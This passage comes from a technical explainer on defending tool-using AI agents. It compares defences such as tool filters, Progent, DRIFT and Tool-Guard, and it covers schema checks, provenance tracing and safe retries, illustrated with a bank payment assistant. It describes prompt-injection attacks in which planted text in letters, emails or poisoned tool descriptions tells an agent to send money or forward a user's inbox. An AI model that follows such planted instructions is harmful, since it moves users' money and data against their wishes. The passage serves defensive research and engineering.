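The benchmark reports two main figures. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Task completion, which the researchers call utility, is the share in which the agent does what the user asked. They measure utility both with and without an attack. A defence needs good results on both figures, because an agent could prevent every attack by refusing every call, but it would then complete no tasks that need a tool.

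With GPT-4o and no defence, the attacker succeeded in roughly half the cases. The tool filter cut the attacker's success rate to 7.5%, while task completion under attack rose from 50.0% to 56.3%. The filter did well because many user tasks only require reading, whereas the attacker usually needs a tool that sends or changes something.

Debenedetti and colleagues identify three situations in which the filter fails:

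- The agent can't tell which tools it needs until it has seen the result of an earlier call.
- The task's own tools are enough for the attack, which was true of 17% of the test cases. An agent that is paying a bill has to keep the payment tool, and a thief needs nothing else.
- The user gives the agent several tasks in one conversation. Planted text can tell the agent to wait for a task that brings back the right tool.

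These figures are from 2024, and AgentDojo's original attack is now too weak to test some newer models. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5 without any defence.

### Allowlists that refuse by default

With the tool filter, a model writes a new list each time, whereas people write an allowlist in advance for each category of task. FINOS recommends that the check also depend on the type of customer and the business situation, so a bank could keep separate lists for private and business customers.

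Refusal by default matters most when the set of tools changes. If the bank adds `export_statement`, which emails a file to the customer's accountant, no task can use it until someone adds it to a list of allowed tools. If the bank instead kept a list of forbidden tools, every task could use the new tool until someone forbade it.

An allowlist is limited by its coarse categories. A list of tool names can let a payment task use `transfer`, but it can't restrict the payment to the electricity company. More categories would make the lists more precise, but would also mean more rules to maintain and more chances of misclassifying a request. FINOS warns that overly strict rules can block legitimate operations. It advises firms to test rule changes before deployment and to monitor how often the rules refuse valid calls.

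Rules that also cover arguments can be more precise. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that checks every call against a list of such rules, which they call a policy. Written out in simplified form, a rule for the electricity bill could be:

```
allow transfer when payee_id = "P-17" and amount <= 84.50
```

When the model calls a tool, Progent collects the rules for that tool and puts those that forbid calls before those that allow them. It then applies the first rule whose conditions match the call. If none matches, Progent refuses the call and normally sends the model a message with the reason, so that it can try something else. This check doesn't use a language model, so planted text can't override the rules.

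A company can also set permanent rules that take priority over the rules for a single task. If a bank forbids transfers above $10,000, no task-specific rule can allow one. People write the permanent rules, but a language model writes the task-specific ones because nobody could write them by hand for every request.

### Rules on state and order

A tool can be right for a task and still be wrong at this moment, as with the plumber's payment. To catch this, the orchestrator has to keep a record of what has happened. FINOS recommends state machines, which are lists of the states a process can be in and the events that move it from one to the next. For a payment, the bank might use this one:

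| Current state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | `list_payees` returns P-17 | P-17 found |
| P-17 found | the customer confirms P-17 in the app | P-17 confirmed |
| P-17 confirmed | `transfer` to P-17 runs | Start |

The orchestrator allows `transfer` only in the state where the customer has confirmed the payee. That state must include the payee's number, because otherwise a confirmation for the electricity company would also allow a payment to the landlord. The orchestrator must also return to the start state after each transfer, or a hijacked agent could use one confirmation for ten payments. The bank's app must record the confirmation itself when the customer taps the button, because if the model could do so, planted text could make it record a confirmation the customer never gave.

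Other ordering rules cover combinations of tools. FINOS mentions dangerous sequences, such as gathering data and then taking an unauthorized action. A bank could, for example, forbid an agent that has exported a customer's transactions from emailing anyone outside the bank in the same session. FINOS also mentions points in a sequence where a person must approve the next step, and recommends that no single agent be able to complete an entire high-risk process.

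Order rules cover only the sequences that someone thought of, and they also block unusual but harmless ones. For example, if a customer gives the payee's number directly, the assistant doesn't need to search for it, but the state machine above would block the payment until someone added a path for that case. Processes with many exceptions therefore need many rules, so order rules work best for routine operations such as payments.

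### Fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted text

A system can also have a model write an order rule for each task, as long as the model does so before any attacker can influence it. *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this in three stages.

Before the agent reads any outside data, a planner reads the user's request and writes down the shortest sequence of tools that should complete the task, along with a checklist of the values each tool should receive. If the user asks for a flight from Paris to London, the checklist prevents a planted instruction from making the agent use the same booking tool for a flight from London to New York.

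Second, a validator compares each call with the plan while the agent works. If a call departs from the plan, the validator approves it if the tool only reads data. If the tool changes data or affects third parties, such as one that sends email, a language model judges whether the call still serves the user's request. If the model rejects the call, DRIFT asks the user, although the experiments counted these cases as refusals.

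Third, another model inspects everything the tools return and removes instructions that conflict with the user's request before the agent can store them.

Li and colleagues tested the stages on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini:

| Version | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.7% | 48.3% | 63.6% |
| Fixed plan only | 2.1% | 36.2% | 43.2% |
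| Plan that can change | 5.4% | 45.8% | 58.5% |
| Plan that can change, with planted instructions removed | 1.4% | 50.9% | 57.3% |

A fixed plan stopped nearly all attacks, but it also reduced the number of tasks the agent completed without an attack by about a third. Letting the plan change recovered most of these tasks but allowed some attacks to succeed. Fixed and changeable plans did about equally well on tasks with one or two calls, but the fixed plan's success rate fell sharply on tasks with three or more. Longer tasks depend more on what searches and files contain, which isn't known when the plan is made.

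Approving every read-only call also carries some risk. A read-only call can't move money, but it can bring in more text from an attacker, and the language model that labels calls as read-only could be wrong.

Li and colleagues also compared DRIFT with other defences. One was CaMeL, which derives a strict program from the user's request and controls where each piece of data may go. The figures are for GPT-4o-mini under attack, and the tokens are the total for a full run without an attack:

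| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 48.3% | 0.82 |
| Tool filter | 7.6% | 50.4% | 0.49 |
| Progent | 9.4% | 45.6% | 2.60 |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 35.4% | 6.09 |
| DRIFT | 1.4% | 50.9% | 2.37 |

The tool filter did well for such a simple method, and it even saved tokens because the model had fewer descriptions to read.

The ranking of the more complex systems is less certain because each team gets the best results for its own system. In their own test with GPT-4o, Shi, He and colleagues found that Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% without a notable loss in task completion. The two tests give very different impressions of Progent, but they don't contradict each other because they used different models.

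Ma and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on DRIFT, tested Progent and DRIFT against an attacker that revises its planted text after seeing which attempts succeed. With GPT-4o-mini, this attacker succeeded in 52.4% of cases without a defence, 7.7% against Progent and 6.4% against DRIFT. When there was no attack, Progent reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points on the models tested. DRIFT reduced it by 18 points on GPT-4o-mini and by 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5, from 70.2% to 45.6%, which is a large loss for a model that already resists simple attacks.

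### Who decides what kind of task it is?

All these mechanisms depend on a judgement about what the user wants. In the example of the landlord's letter with the hidden payment instruction, the user's request to summarise the letter is an inquiry, so `transfer` should be off limits. But if the agent's own model classifies the request after reading the letter, the hidden instruction may lead it to choose "payment" instead. The allowlist would then permit `transfer`, and the check would approve the attacker's call even though it was following its rules.

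The safest solution is to keep the decision away from language models. If a bank customer presses a "Pay a bill" button before typing, the button sets the category and planted text can't change it. This suits a bank with a few well-defined services, but not an assistant that accepts any request.

The next best solution is to let a model decide, but only from the user's words. The tool filter, DRIFT's planner and Progent's first policy all use a model that has not yet seen outside data. This protects the decision from text in emails, files and web pages, but the model can still make mistakes, such as misreading the question about the landlord.

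A decision made that early may also be too narrow, so Progent allows its policy to change during the task. After each call, a model first decides whether the policy may need an update, without seeing what the tool returned. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new policy. An attacker can influence this proposal, so Progent compares it with the current policy before applying it.

Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. The new policy P′ is a narrowing if

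```
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)
```

which means that P′ allows nothing that P refuses. Progent checks this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver searches for a call that P′ allows and P refuses. If there is none, Progent applies the update automatically. If there is one, the update is an expansion and needs approval.

If the current policy allows payments of up to $84.50 to P-17, lowering the limit to $80 narrows the policy. Adding P-40 as a second payee expands it, because the solver can find a call, such as $10 to P-40, that only the new policy allows. Even if an attacker controls what the model proposes, the model can't expand its own permissions without approval.

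This guarantee depends on the quality of the initial policy and the approvals. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's security depends on correct and complete policies, and that malicious tool results may cause an update to loosen them. Requiring approval for expansions answers the second objection if the person or rule that approves them rejects unsafe ones.

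However, Progent's best-known result, an attack success rate of 1.0%, doesn't test the guarantee. It comes from a setting that imitated a careless user by approving every expansion automatically, so the solver blocked nothing. The low rate instead shows that GPT-4o usually wrote sensible policies. Attack success was 2.5% when the first policy was never updated, slightly below 1.0% when Progent rejected all expansions, and 0% when a security-conscious person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had little to do during a task.

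### When the tool descriptions are the untrusted text

An attacker may still influence a plan made before the agent reads any emails or files. The planner has to read tool descriptions to know which tools exist, and an outsider may have written some of those descriptions.

In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker plants instructions in these descriptions. In one example, the attacker writes in the description of a tool that reads an account balance that the agent must first transfer $100 to a certain account as a security check. Unlike in the attacks in the previous section, the agent never has to choose the poisoned tool. It only has to read the description in its list of tools, and an agent that follows the instruction sends the money with the bank's genuine transfer tool.

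The researchers poisoned about 40% of the tools in each AgentDojo environment, choosing ones that tasks rarely use. They also wrote extra text to mislead the models that generate policies for Progent and DRIFT. The table shows the results for GPT-4o on 97 tasks, with each pair of figures giving the rate without and with the defence:

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
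|---|---|---|---|
| Tool filter | 42.3% → 10.3% | 48.5% → 55.7% | 78.4% → 69.1% |
| DRIFT | 20.6% → 24.7% | 54.6% → 44.3% | 76.3% → 68.0% |
| Progent | 32.0% → 19.6% | 48.5% → 13.4% | 73.2% → 43.3% |
| Tool-Guard | 43.3% → 2.1% | 54.6% → 58.8% | 76.3% → 72.2% |

DRIFT gave no protection here. The apparent increase was four tasks, which may be chance. Progent stopped some attacks but also most of the user's work. The much simpler tool filter did better than both, probably because the tasks rarely needed the poisoned tools, so the filter often removed those tools and the planted text with them.

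Tool-Guard, the researchers' own defence, uses isolated planning. It keeps one list of tools that seem to be influenced by another tool's description and a second list of all the others. Every tool starts on the second list. The model plans its next step separately for each list, seeing only the descriptions on that list, and may answer that no tool there is suitable. Before the chosen call runs, a language model checks whether the tool fits the user's request and the steps so far, and separately checks whether the arguments come from the request or from earlier results. If a call fails, Tool-Guard moves its tool to the first list and the model plans again.

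In the balance example, the poisoned description first leads the model to call the transfer tool. The checks find that the user never asked for a transfer and find no source for the account number, so Tool-Guard moves the transfer tool to the first list. When the model plans again with that list, the poisoned description is absent, so nothing prompts it to use the transfer tool. The other list includes the poisoned description but not the transfer tool. The model can then read the balance as the user wanted. The transfer tool is still available if the user later asks for a payment.

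In an experiment that kept the checks but removed the separate lists, attack success stayed at 2.1%, but task completion under attack fell from 58.8% to 26.8%. So the checks stop the attacks, and the separate planning helps the agent return to its task after a refusal.

Tool-Guard has several weaknesses. The prompt printed in the paper gives the model both lists in one request and instructs it to choose from only one, which separates them much less than the two independent plans in the algorithm. The first check also reads the description of the tool it is judging, so an attacker who can poison the transfer tool's description can insert text into the check's input. When the researchers poisoned frequently used tools, attack success with GPT-4o-mini was 19.6% without the defence and a low single-digit percentage with it. The checks also refuse some valid calls. GPT-4o failed to summarise an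 article and send it to a colleague. The researchers attributed this to the task's similarity to one of the attacks, which posts private messages to a public channel.

It is also slow. An average banking task without an attack took 4.0 seconds with no defence, 5.7 with Progent, 14.8 with Tool-Guard and 33.7 with DRIFT.

Another option is to replace the descriptions before any planner reads them. For example, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose in *TRUSTDESC* to generate new descriptions from the tools' code. This requires access to the code, which a company has for its own tools but often not for tools that run on someone else's server.

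### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

The main objection to all these checks is that the most useful requests can't be matched to tools in advance. If a user asks an assistant to do everything on a to-do list, the right tools depend on what is on the list. A narrow policy then blocks legitimate work, and a broad one also allows the attacker's calls. Ye and colleagues think accurate security policies are hard to write for tool calls in general.

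Good evidence supports this objection. *AgentDyn* (2026) introduced a benchmark of open-ended tasks, and nearly all the defences with near-perfect results on earlier benchmarks did poorly on it. Of the seven defences tested, CaMeL completed no tasks, and most of the others refused far too many calls. DRIFT did best, but Li and colleagues describe its results as poor too.

Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves open. Some requests state everything, such as a change of address that includes the new address. Others name the action but leave the details to a file, such as a request to pay the bill in a certain document. The most open requests leave even the action to outside text, such as a request to do the tasks on a to-do list. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, AgentDojo's original attack succeeded on 87.5% of the most open tasks, compared with 63.9% and 43.3%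 for the other two groups.

Progent and DRIFT kept attack success at or below 11% in every group. But Ma and colleagues explain that on many of the most open tasks, the two systems allowed only tools that read data. An agent with such a policy can read the to-do list but can't carry out a task on it that sends or changes something. The low attack success therefore comes partly from blocking actions that the user's task requires.

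One answer is to start with a narrow policy and expand it with approval. In an example from Shi, He and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first, Progent allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent Slack messages, so the agent needs three more tools, which someone has to approve. Once the agent knows the user's Slack name, Progent narrows the new permission to that one recipient. If one of the messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the agent would need the tool that sends email, and that expansion would also need approval.

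This makes open-ended tasks possible, but the solver can't distinguish the good expansion from the bad one because both requests come from text that the agent has just read. The approver has to recognise the difference. The 6% figure may not hold for work that is mainly open-ended tasks, and an approver who sees many expansions may stop reading them.

The check doesn't have to predict every tool. Most tools in a typical task only look things up, and a developer can allow many of these without knowing the plan. Only the few calls that send, delete, publish or pay need a clear basis in the user's request. In the bank assistant, only `transfer` moves money. A rule that allows `transfer` only when the user explicitly requests a payment would prevent the $500 mistake without affecting inquiries.

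The objection is therefore strongest for general assistants that may send messages, change files and spend money based on what they read. For them, a check has to either interrupt the user or refuse part of the work. The objection is much weaker for an agent with a few well-defined services. FINOS's approach of listing tools for each category of task suits a bank better than a personal assistant.

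Some attacks work even when the tool fits the task perfectly. If a customer explicitly asks the assistant to pay the bill in a file, `transfer` is the right tool and the customer has the authority to request the payment. An attacker who can edit the file can still redirect the payment by changing the account number.

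## Which wrong arguments pass a schema check, and what catches them?

Even when `transfer` is the right tool for a task, the model may fill in the wrong account, date or amount. A schema check catches values with the wrong type or format, but many wrong values have the right type and format.

### A stricter schema for the transfer tool

The first schema for `transfer` accepted any text as an account number. A stricter one also fixes the format of each value. Suppose the bank now lets customers schedule payments, so the tool takes a date as well:

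```json
{
  "name": "transfer",
  "description": "Send money from the customer's account to a saved payee",
  "strict": true,
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "from_account": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^A-[0-9]{3}$" },
      "payee_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^P-[0-9]{2}$" },
      "amount": {
        "type": "number", "minimum": 0.01, "maximum": 10000,
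        "description": "Amount in dollars, for example 84.50"
      },
      "date": { "type": "string", "format": "date" }
    },
    "required": ["from_account", "payee_id", "amount", "date"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The two patterns accept A-204 and P-17 but not "my current account". The date must have the form 2027-03-04, and the `additionalProperties` line forbids parameters that the schema doesn't list. If a parameter has only a few valid values, the schema can list them all. PAIML's *Schema-Driven Validation*, part of a course for developers, gives a file format as an example. Without a list, the model might pass "JSON", "Json" or "application/json".

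Software can enforce the schema while the model is writing the call or after it has finished. The ordinary schema check runs afterward, rejecting an amount such as "84 dollars 50" and making the model write the call again.

The second method, constrained decoding, prevents the model from writing such a call at all. A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and software picks one according to those probabilities. With constrained decoding, the provider first turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which tokens may come next. The software then sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scales up the rest. If p(t) is the model's probability for an allowed token t, the new probability is

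```
p′(t) = p(t) / (sum of p(u) over all allowed tokens u)
```

Suppose the model has reached the amount and gives 60% probability to a quotation mark, which would begin "84 dollars 50", 30% to the token 84 and 10% to 85. The grammar forbids the quotation mark because a number can't begin with one, so the probability of 84 rises to 0.30 / 0.40 = 75% and that of 85 to 25%. The output will now be a number, but 84 is still only three times as likely as 85. Constrained decoding fixes the form of a value but doesn't make the right number more likely relative to a wrong one.

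A schema check can hide missing information in a request. If the schema requires a date and the customer hasn't mentioned one, the model has to make one up. A developer can avoid this by also accepting `null` (an empty value) and having the tool ask the customer or use today's date when it receives `null`.

### What strict modes guarantee

Providers offer constrained decoding for tool calls as "strict mode". Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) announced the company's version as a beta in November 2025, and it became generally available in February 2026.

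Providers give different advice on what developers still have to check. According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, there is "no need to validate and retry tool calls" in strict mode. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, also recommends strict mode but warns that it doesn't replace validation in the application. The AWS advice is safer, because strict mode has gaps even as a schema check. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists several:

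- If the model refuses a request for safety reasons or reaches its length limit, the output may not match the schema.
- The model may change the capitalisation of a value from a fixed list, so software should ignore case when it compares such values.
- Strict mode doesn't support minimum and maximum numbers or limits on text length. The API rejects a schema that contains them, so the bank would have to enforce its $10,000 limit elsewhere.
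- One request can contain at most 20 strict tools.

OpenAI's *Structured outputs* lists `minimum` and `maximum` among the supported constraints, though not for fine-tuned models. The `transfer` schema above should therefore work in strict mode with OpenAI's standard models, while Anthropic's API would reject it. OpenAI also requires the model to fill in every parameter, so developers have to let optional parameters be `null`.

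A developer can also lose strict mode without noticing. If the `strict` setting is missing, OpenAI's Responses API tries to convert the schema to a strict one. If that fails, it falls back to ordinary function calling, which doesn't guarantee that the model's arguments match the schema. The request still succeeds, and the only sign is the value `strict: false` in the response. An ordinary schema check inside the tool covers all these cases and adds almost no overhead.

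### Values that fit the schema but not the request

Suppose a customer asks the assistant to pay the $84.50 electricity bill from the current account on March 4. Each of the following mistakes would pass the schema:

| Parameter | Correct value | Value in the call | How the mistake could happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| `from_account` | A-204 | A-311 | The conversation also mentioned the brother's account |
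| `payee_id` | P-17 | P-71 | The model swapped two digits |
| `amount` | 84.50 | 8450 | The bill's data file gives the amount in cents |
| `date` | 2027-03-04 | 2027-04-03 | The bill says 03/04, which means April 3 in many countries |

A tighter schema wouldn't help much. A pattern that rejects A-311 would also stop the brother from using his own account, and a maximum below $8,450 would block customers who need to make a large payment. The schema is the same for every request, but whether these values are right depends on who is asking and what for.

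Text parameters have a further problem, which the next section covers: an attacker can write a value that the sink reads as a command.

### What one wrong argument does to a task

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured how much damage a wrong value does when it fits the schema. Each model ran the same task twice with simulated calendar, weather, medical or shopping tools. The first run was normal. In the second, software intercepted the agent's first tool call and replaced one argument with such a value, for example Manchester instead of London, another patient's number or a date 180 days off. The agent received the result for the wrong value and carried on.

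A program then graded each run without using a language model. A run was correct only if the agent had called the right tools with the right arguments, made the right changes and reported values that the correct calls return. The table shows the share of runs that failed:

| Model | Normal run | One wrong argument | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 53.1% | 89.1% | +36.0 |
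| o3-mini | 22.9% | 57.1% | +34.3 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 42.3% | 75.4% | +33.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.7% | 62.3% | +32.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 33.7% | 58.3% | +24.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.9% | 69.7% | +2.9 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 94.9% | 95.4% | +0.6 |
| All 1,085 pairs | 52.4% | 74.5% | +22.0 |

The last two models look robust only because they rarely completed a tool call. Gemini-2.0-Flash ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so there was usually no argument to replace. Gurram therefore also looked at the 376 pairs in which the altered run made at least one call and no call failed validation. In those pairs, the failure rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. This comparison is less rigorous than the overall one because it selects pairs by what happened in the altered run.

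The agents could have recovered by noticing the odd result and repeating the call, but in 157 of the 286 pairs where only the normal run succeeded, the agent never repeated the call with the right value. These agents had an advantage over an agent that makes its own mistake, because they had usually written the right value and the result didn't match their call. If a model writes "Manchester" by mistake and gets the weather for Manchester, the result matches the call.

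The damage was also hard to see from the final answers. A majority vote of three language models judging the same pairs put the increase at only 2.5 points. The judges marked about two thirds of the answers wrong in both kinds of run, partly because their reference texts described each task without giving the correct answer.

Gurram also tested a simple monitor that makes the agent give up after two tool errors, or when its answer contains a number that no tool returned. On 475 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the monitor made the agent give up on 186. The agent had failed 100 of those without the monitor, but giving up on 186 tasks at random would have caught about 130 failures, so the monitor was no better than chance. It also did not detect the altered arguments, because a call with a valid but wrong value runs without an error.

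The size of these effects may not carry over to current agents. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and the test setup was unusual. The prompt left out the tools' schemas, so models often guessed the parameter names. When Gurram added the schemas, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy in normal runs rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. Also, if a model wrote a call and its final answer together, the software never ran the call. Newer models may notice odd results more often, but the schema check would still pass all of these arguments.

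### Checks that use information outside the call

Catching these values requires information that the schema lacks. The simplest to add is a per-customer limit. If this customer may send at most $2,000 a day, the bank will refuse the $8,450 payment. AWS recommends enforcing such rules at a gateway, a program between the orchestrator and the tools, so that a company can change a limit without changing the tool. But a limit misses mistakes that fall below it. If the bill were $8.45, a payment of $845 would pass.

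Other rules concern how arguments fit together. AWS gives the example of a date range whose start must come before its end. The bank might also require a day's notice for payments above $1,000. A $1,500 payment dated today would then break the rule, even though the amount and the date are each valid on their own. Standard JSON Schema has no general way to compare two arguments, so this rule needs ordinary code.

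The bank can also check its own records to confirm that P-71 is one of this customer's saved payees and that the account holds enough money. If the electricity company sends its bills through the bank, the records also contain the amount and the due date, which would show that both 8450 and April 3 are wrong. For other payees, the bank can compare the amount with past payments and ask the customer about any payment that is a hundred times the usual sum. Records can change between the check and the payment, so the tool should check the balance again when it moves the money.

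For some parameters, the best solution is not to ask the model for a value. OpenAI advises developers not to make a model fill in arguments that the application already has. In its example, the refund tool has no parameters, and the application adds the order number. The bank could likewise replace `from_account` with a choice between "current" and "savings". The tool would then look up the logged-in customer's matching account, so the model couldn't choose the brother's account.

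The bank could instead write a schema for each customer that lists only that customer's accounts. But the provider has to compile every new schema, which delays the first request that uses it. Anthropic also warns that schemas don't get the same protection for health data as messages do, so a hospital shouldn't list its patients in a schema.

The tool should also use the customer's identity when it contacts other systems. PAIML recommends passing on the user's access token, a credential issued at login, so that the database applies that person's existing permissions. If planted text causes the model to request another customer's data, the database rejects the request. This prevents the confused deputy problem, but the model can still choose the customer's savings account instead of the current account, because the customer is allowed to use both.

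### Tracing where a value came from

A payment of $94.50 instead of $84.50 might still pass all these checks. The difference is too small for a limit to catch, and the bank may have no record of the bill. Only comparing the amount with what the customer wrote would then catch the error.

This requires provenance, a record of where each value came from. The orchestrator already has every message and tool result that the model received. For each argument, it can look for the value in that material and check whether the source is acceptable for that parameter:

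| Argument | Acceptable source | Where the value appears | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `payee_id`: P-17 | result of `list_payees` | result of `list_payees` | run |
| `amount`: 84.50 | customer's message | customer's message | run |
| `amount`: 94.50 | customer's message | nowhere | ask the customer |
| `payee_id`: P-40 | result of `list_payees` | an uploaded letter | refuse |

In the last row, the number comes from a letter that anyone could have written. A provenance check meant to stop attackers therefore has to test how trustworthy a source is, not only whether the value appears somewhere. Tool-Guard's check on arguments and CaMeL's control over where data may go use the same idea.

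Many correct values don't appear word for word in any source. A customer may ask to pay half the rent, or to pay tomorrow. Gurram's grading program similarly had to treat different ways of writing the same time as equal. Without that rule, the measured accuracy of the normal runs fell from 46.8% to 44.1%. A bank could handle common cases with code, for example by converting "tomorrow" into a date, and ask the customer about the rest.

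There is little direct evidence that provenance checks catch accidental mistakes. Gurram tested a check that compared arguments with the request, and it separated the altered runs from the normal ones. But the software was set up to choose values that didn't match the request, so they were easier to catch than real mistakes would be.

### Failures that raise no error

Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, divides the outcomes of an agent's action into three groups:

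- Success: the action has the intended effect.
- Clean failure: the software refuses the action or the action has no effect, and the agent gets a signal that lets it try again.
- Silent failure: the action has the wrong effect and no error appears.

The $8,450 payment would be a silent failure. A check before the call can turn it into a clean failure, but may also refuse valid calls. Althoubi measured this trade-off for shell commands (typed instructions to an operating system) and for edits to program code.

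The test of shell commands used 1,986 valid commands for 482 programs, and four equally large groups of invalid ones. The checker used the shell's own parser to check the syntax, looked for the program on the computer, and compared the command's options with those in the program's help text. Together, these checks caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. A typical command took 2.55 milliseconds to check once the checker had read the program's help text.

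All 198 false alarms came from the options test, because the checker had missed some genuine options in the help texts. The other two tests raised no false alarms and caught half of the invalid commands. That figure reflects the benchmark's design, because two of its four groups had bad syntax or a missing program, and the two tests caught every command in those groups. The share of real mistakes they would catch is unknown.

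A false positive rate of 10% matters more when most commands are valid. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 commands, of which 50 are invalid. The checker would catch about 48 of those but also flag 95 valid ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged commands would be valid. Althoubi addresses this by blocking a command only when it fails one of the two error-free tests, and treating a suspicious option as a warning. Ignoring one ambiguous type of option also cut the false positive rate to 7.0% without causing the checker to miss more invalid commands.

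For code edits, the risk depended on how the edit identified its place in the file. Althoubi prepared 640 edits to 224 Python files and then changed the files slightly, for example by adding a line above the place to edit. This imitates a file that changes between the agent's reading it and editing it. Most of the edits then went as follows:

| How the edit finds its place | Applied correctly | Silent failure |
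|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |
| Exact quotation of the old code | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotation, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Approximate quotation | 97.7% | 2.3% |

If a file has changed, an edit located by line number can still go through in the wrong place, whereas an edit located by quoted text can be rejected when the quotation no longer matches. Approximate matching did well on single edits, but its silent failure rate rose to 39.3% when one request changed two places. Althoubi also built a stricter method that refuses short quotations and unclear matches. It produced one silent failure in 8,320 trials, but applied only 51% of the single edits to changed files.

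The same idea could help the bank. If `transfer` required the payee's name as well as the number, the tool could compare both with its records and reject a call that paired P-71 with the electricity company's name. This check would catch swapped digits but not an attacker who supplies a matching name and number.

Althoubi made the invalid commands and changed files artificially. The only real model output in the study was 42 commands and 9 edits from a Claude model, all of them valid, so the study doesn't show how many real mistakes the checks would catch. The checks also test only whether an action can run as written, so they may pass a valid command that deletes the wrong folder.

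### What a refusal should return

A clean failure only helps if the agent can do something useful with the error. PAIML recommends returning a code for the type of error, the name of the parameter, an explanation, and the expected and received values. For the wrong payment date, the bank might return:

```json
{
  "error": {
    "code": "DATE_AFTER_DUE_DATE",
    "field": "date",
    "message": "The payment date is after the bill's due date",
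    "expected": "2027-03-04 or earlier",
    "received": "2027-04-03",
    "executed": false
  }
}
```

PAIML warns against two common alternatives. The first is a vague message such as "Invalid input", which doesn't tell the model what to correct. The second is silently replacing an invalid value, for example with a default. The call then runs with a value that nobody chose, and the model gets no sign of its mistake. The last line of the bank's message, which is an addition to PAIML's format, tells the model that no money has moved, so it can safely send a corrected call.

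The code should also make clear what to do next. The model can correct a badly formatted date itself, but if the customer lacks permission, it should tell the customer and stop. If a payment is refused because it exceeds a limit, the message should tell the model to confirm the amount with the customer. If the message gives only the maximum of $2,000, the model might pay $2,000 of a supposed $8,450 bill, or split the sum over several days.

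AWS advises leaving internal error reports and information about the company's systems out of the message, because an attacker could use them to plan the next attempt. The bank should also return the same message for an account that doesn't exist as for one that belongs to someone else, so that a hijacked agent can't use the messages to find out which account numbers are real. Like FINOS, AWS recommends an alarm for unusually many refusals, which may also point to a badly written tool.

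### Retrying without paying twice

A refused call has no effect, but a call that times out may have gone through. The bank may have made the payment even though the connection failed before the confirmation arrived. If the agent treats the timeout as a failure and tries again, the customer could pay the electricity bill twice. Both calls have the right tool and the right arguments, so the checks above might not stop the second one.

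Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, propose checking the result before any retry. For the electricity bill, their method would work like this:

1. The orchestrator sends the payment with an idempotency key, a label that identifies this one payment.
2. If the bank clearly reports success or failure, the orchestrator passes that on and stops.
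3. If the answer is unclear, the orchestrator waits briefly and then looks for the payment in the account's records.
4. If the payment is there, the orchestrator reports success. If it is definitely missing, the orchestrator sends it again with the same key. If the records are inconclusive, it waits and looks again, up to a fixed number of times.

The key protects against a duplicate payment when the first payment appears in the records late. If the bank supports such keys, it carries out at most one payment for each key, even if two requests arrive. Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent, the action, its arguments and the approximate time. The orchestrator should keep the key for the retry, because a key computed later could differ and the bank would treat the request as new. But if a customer means to send a friend $20 twice within a few minutes, both payments could get the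 same key, and the bank would drop the second.

The lookup has to check every part of the intended result. If a tool creates an invoice record and then fails before it writes the amount, a check that only looks for the record would report success.

Mansoor and colleagues tested the method in a simulator with Gemini Flash-Lite. One task was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The simulator added timeouts, delayed updates, partly completed actions and conflicts with other changes. At the highest fault level, for example, the chance of a timeout was 35%. The table shows the share of runs with a duplicate action:

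| Fault level | Customer task: plain retry | Customer task: check first | Invoice task: plain retry | Invoice task: check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Medium | 44% | 16% | 52% | 16% |
| High | 72% | 20% | 76% | 20% |

Each figure comes from only 25 runs, and the differences at the low and medium levels of the customer task narrowly miss statistical significance (p = 0.0502 and p = 0.0622). The comparison also favours the new method, because the plain agent's prompt included instructions to retry without checking and to leave out the keys.

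A separate test on the customer task suggests that checking the records helps more than retrying. Agents that retried blindly created duplicates in about 42% of runs and completed about 58% of tasks. Agents that checked the records but never retried created duplicates in about 20% of runs and completed about 80% of tasks. Agents that checked and then retried if necessary created duplicates in about 28% of runs and completed about 72% of tasks. The difference between the last two may be due to chance, but the result gives no reason to retry automatically. For a payment, the bank could check its records and, if the payment is missing, ask the customer before sending it again.

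## How does an argument become an injected query, command, file path or request?

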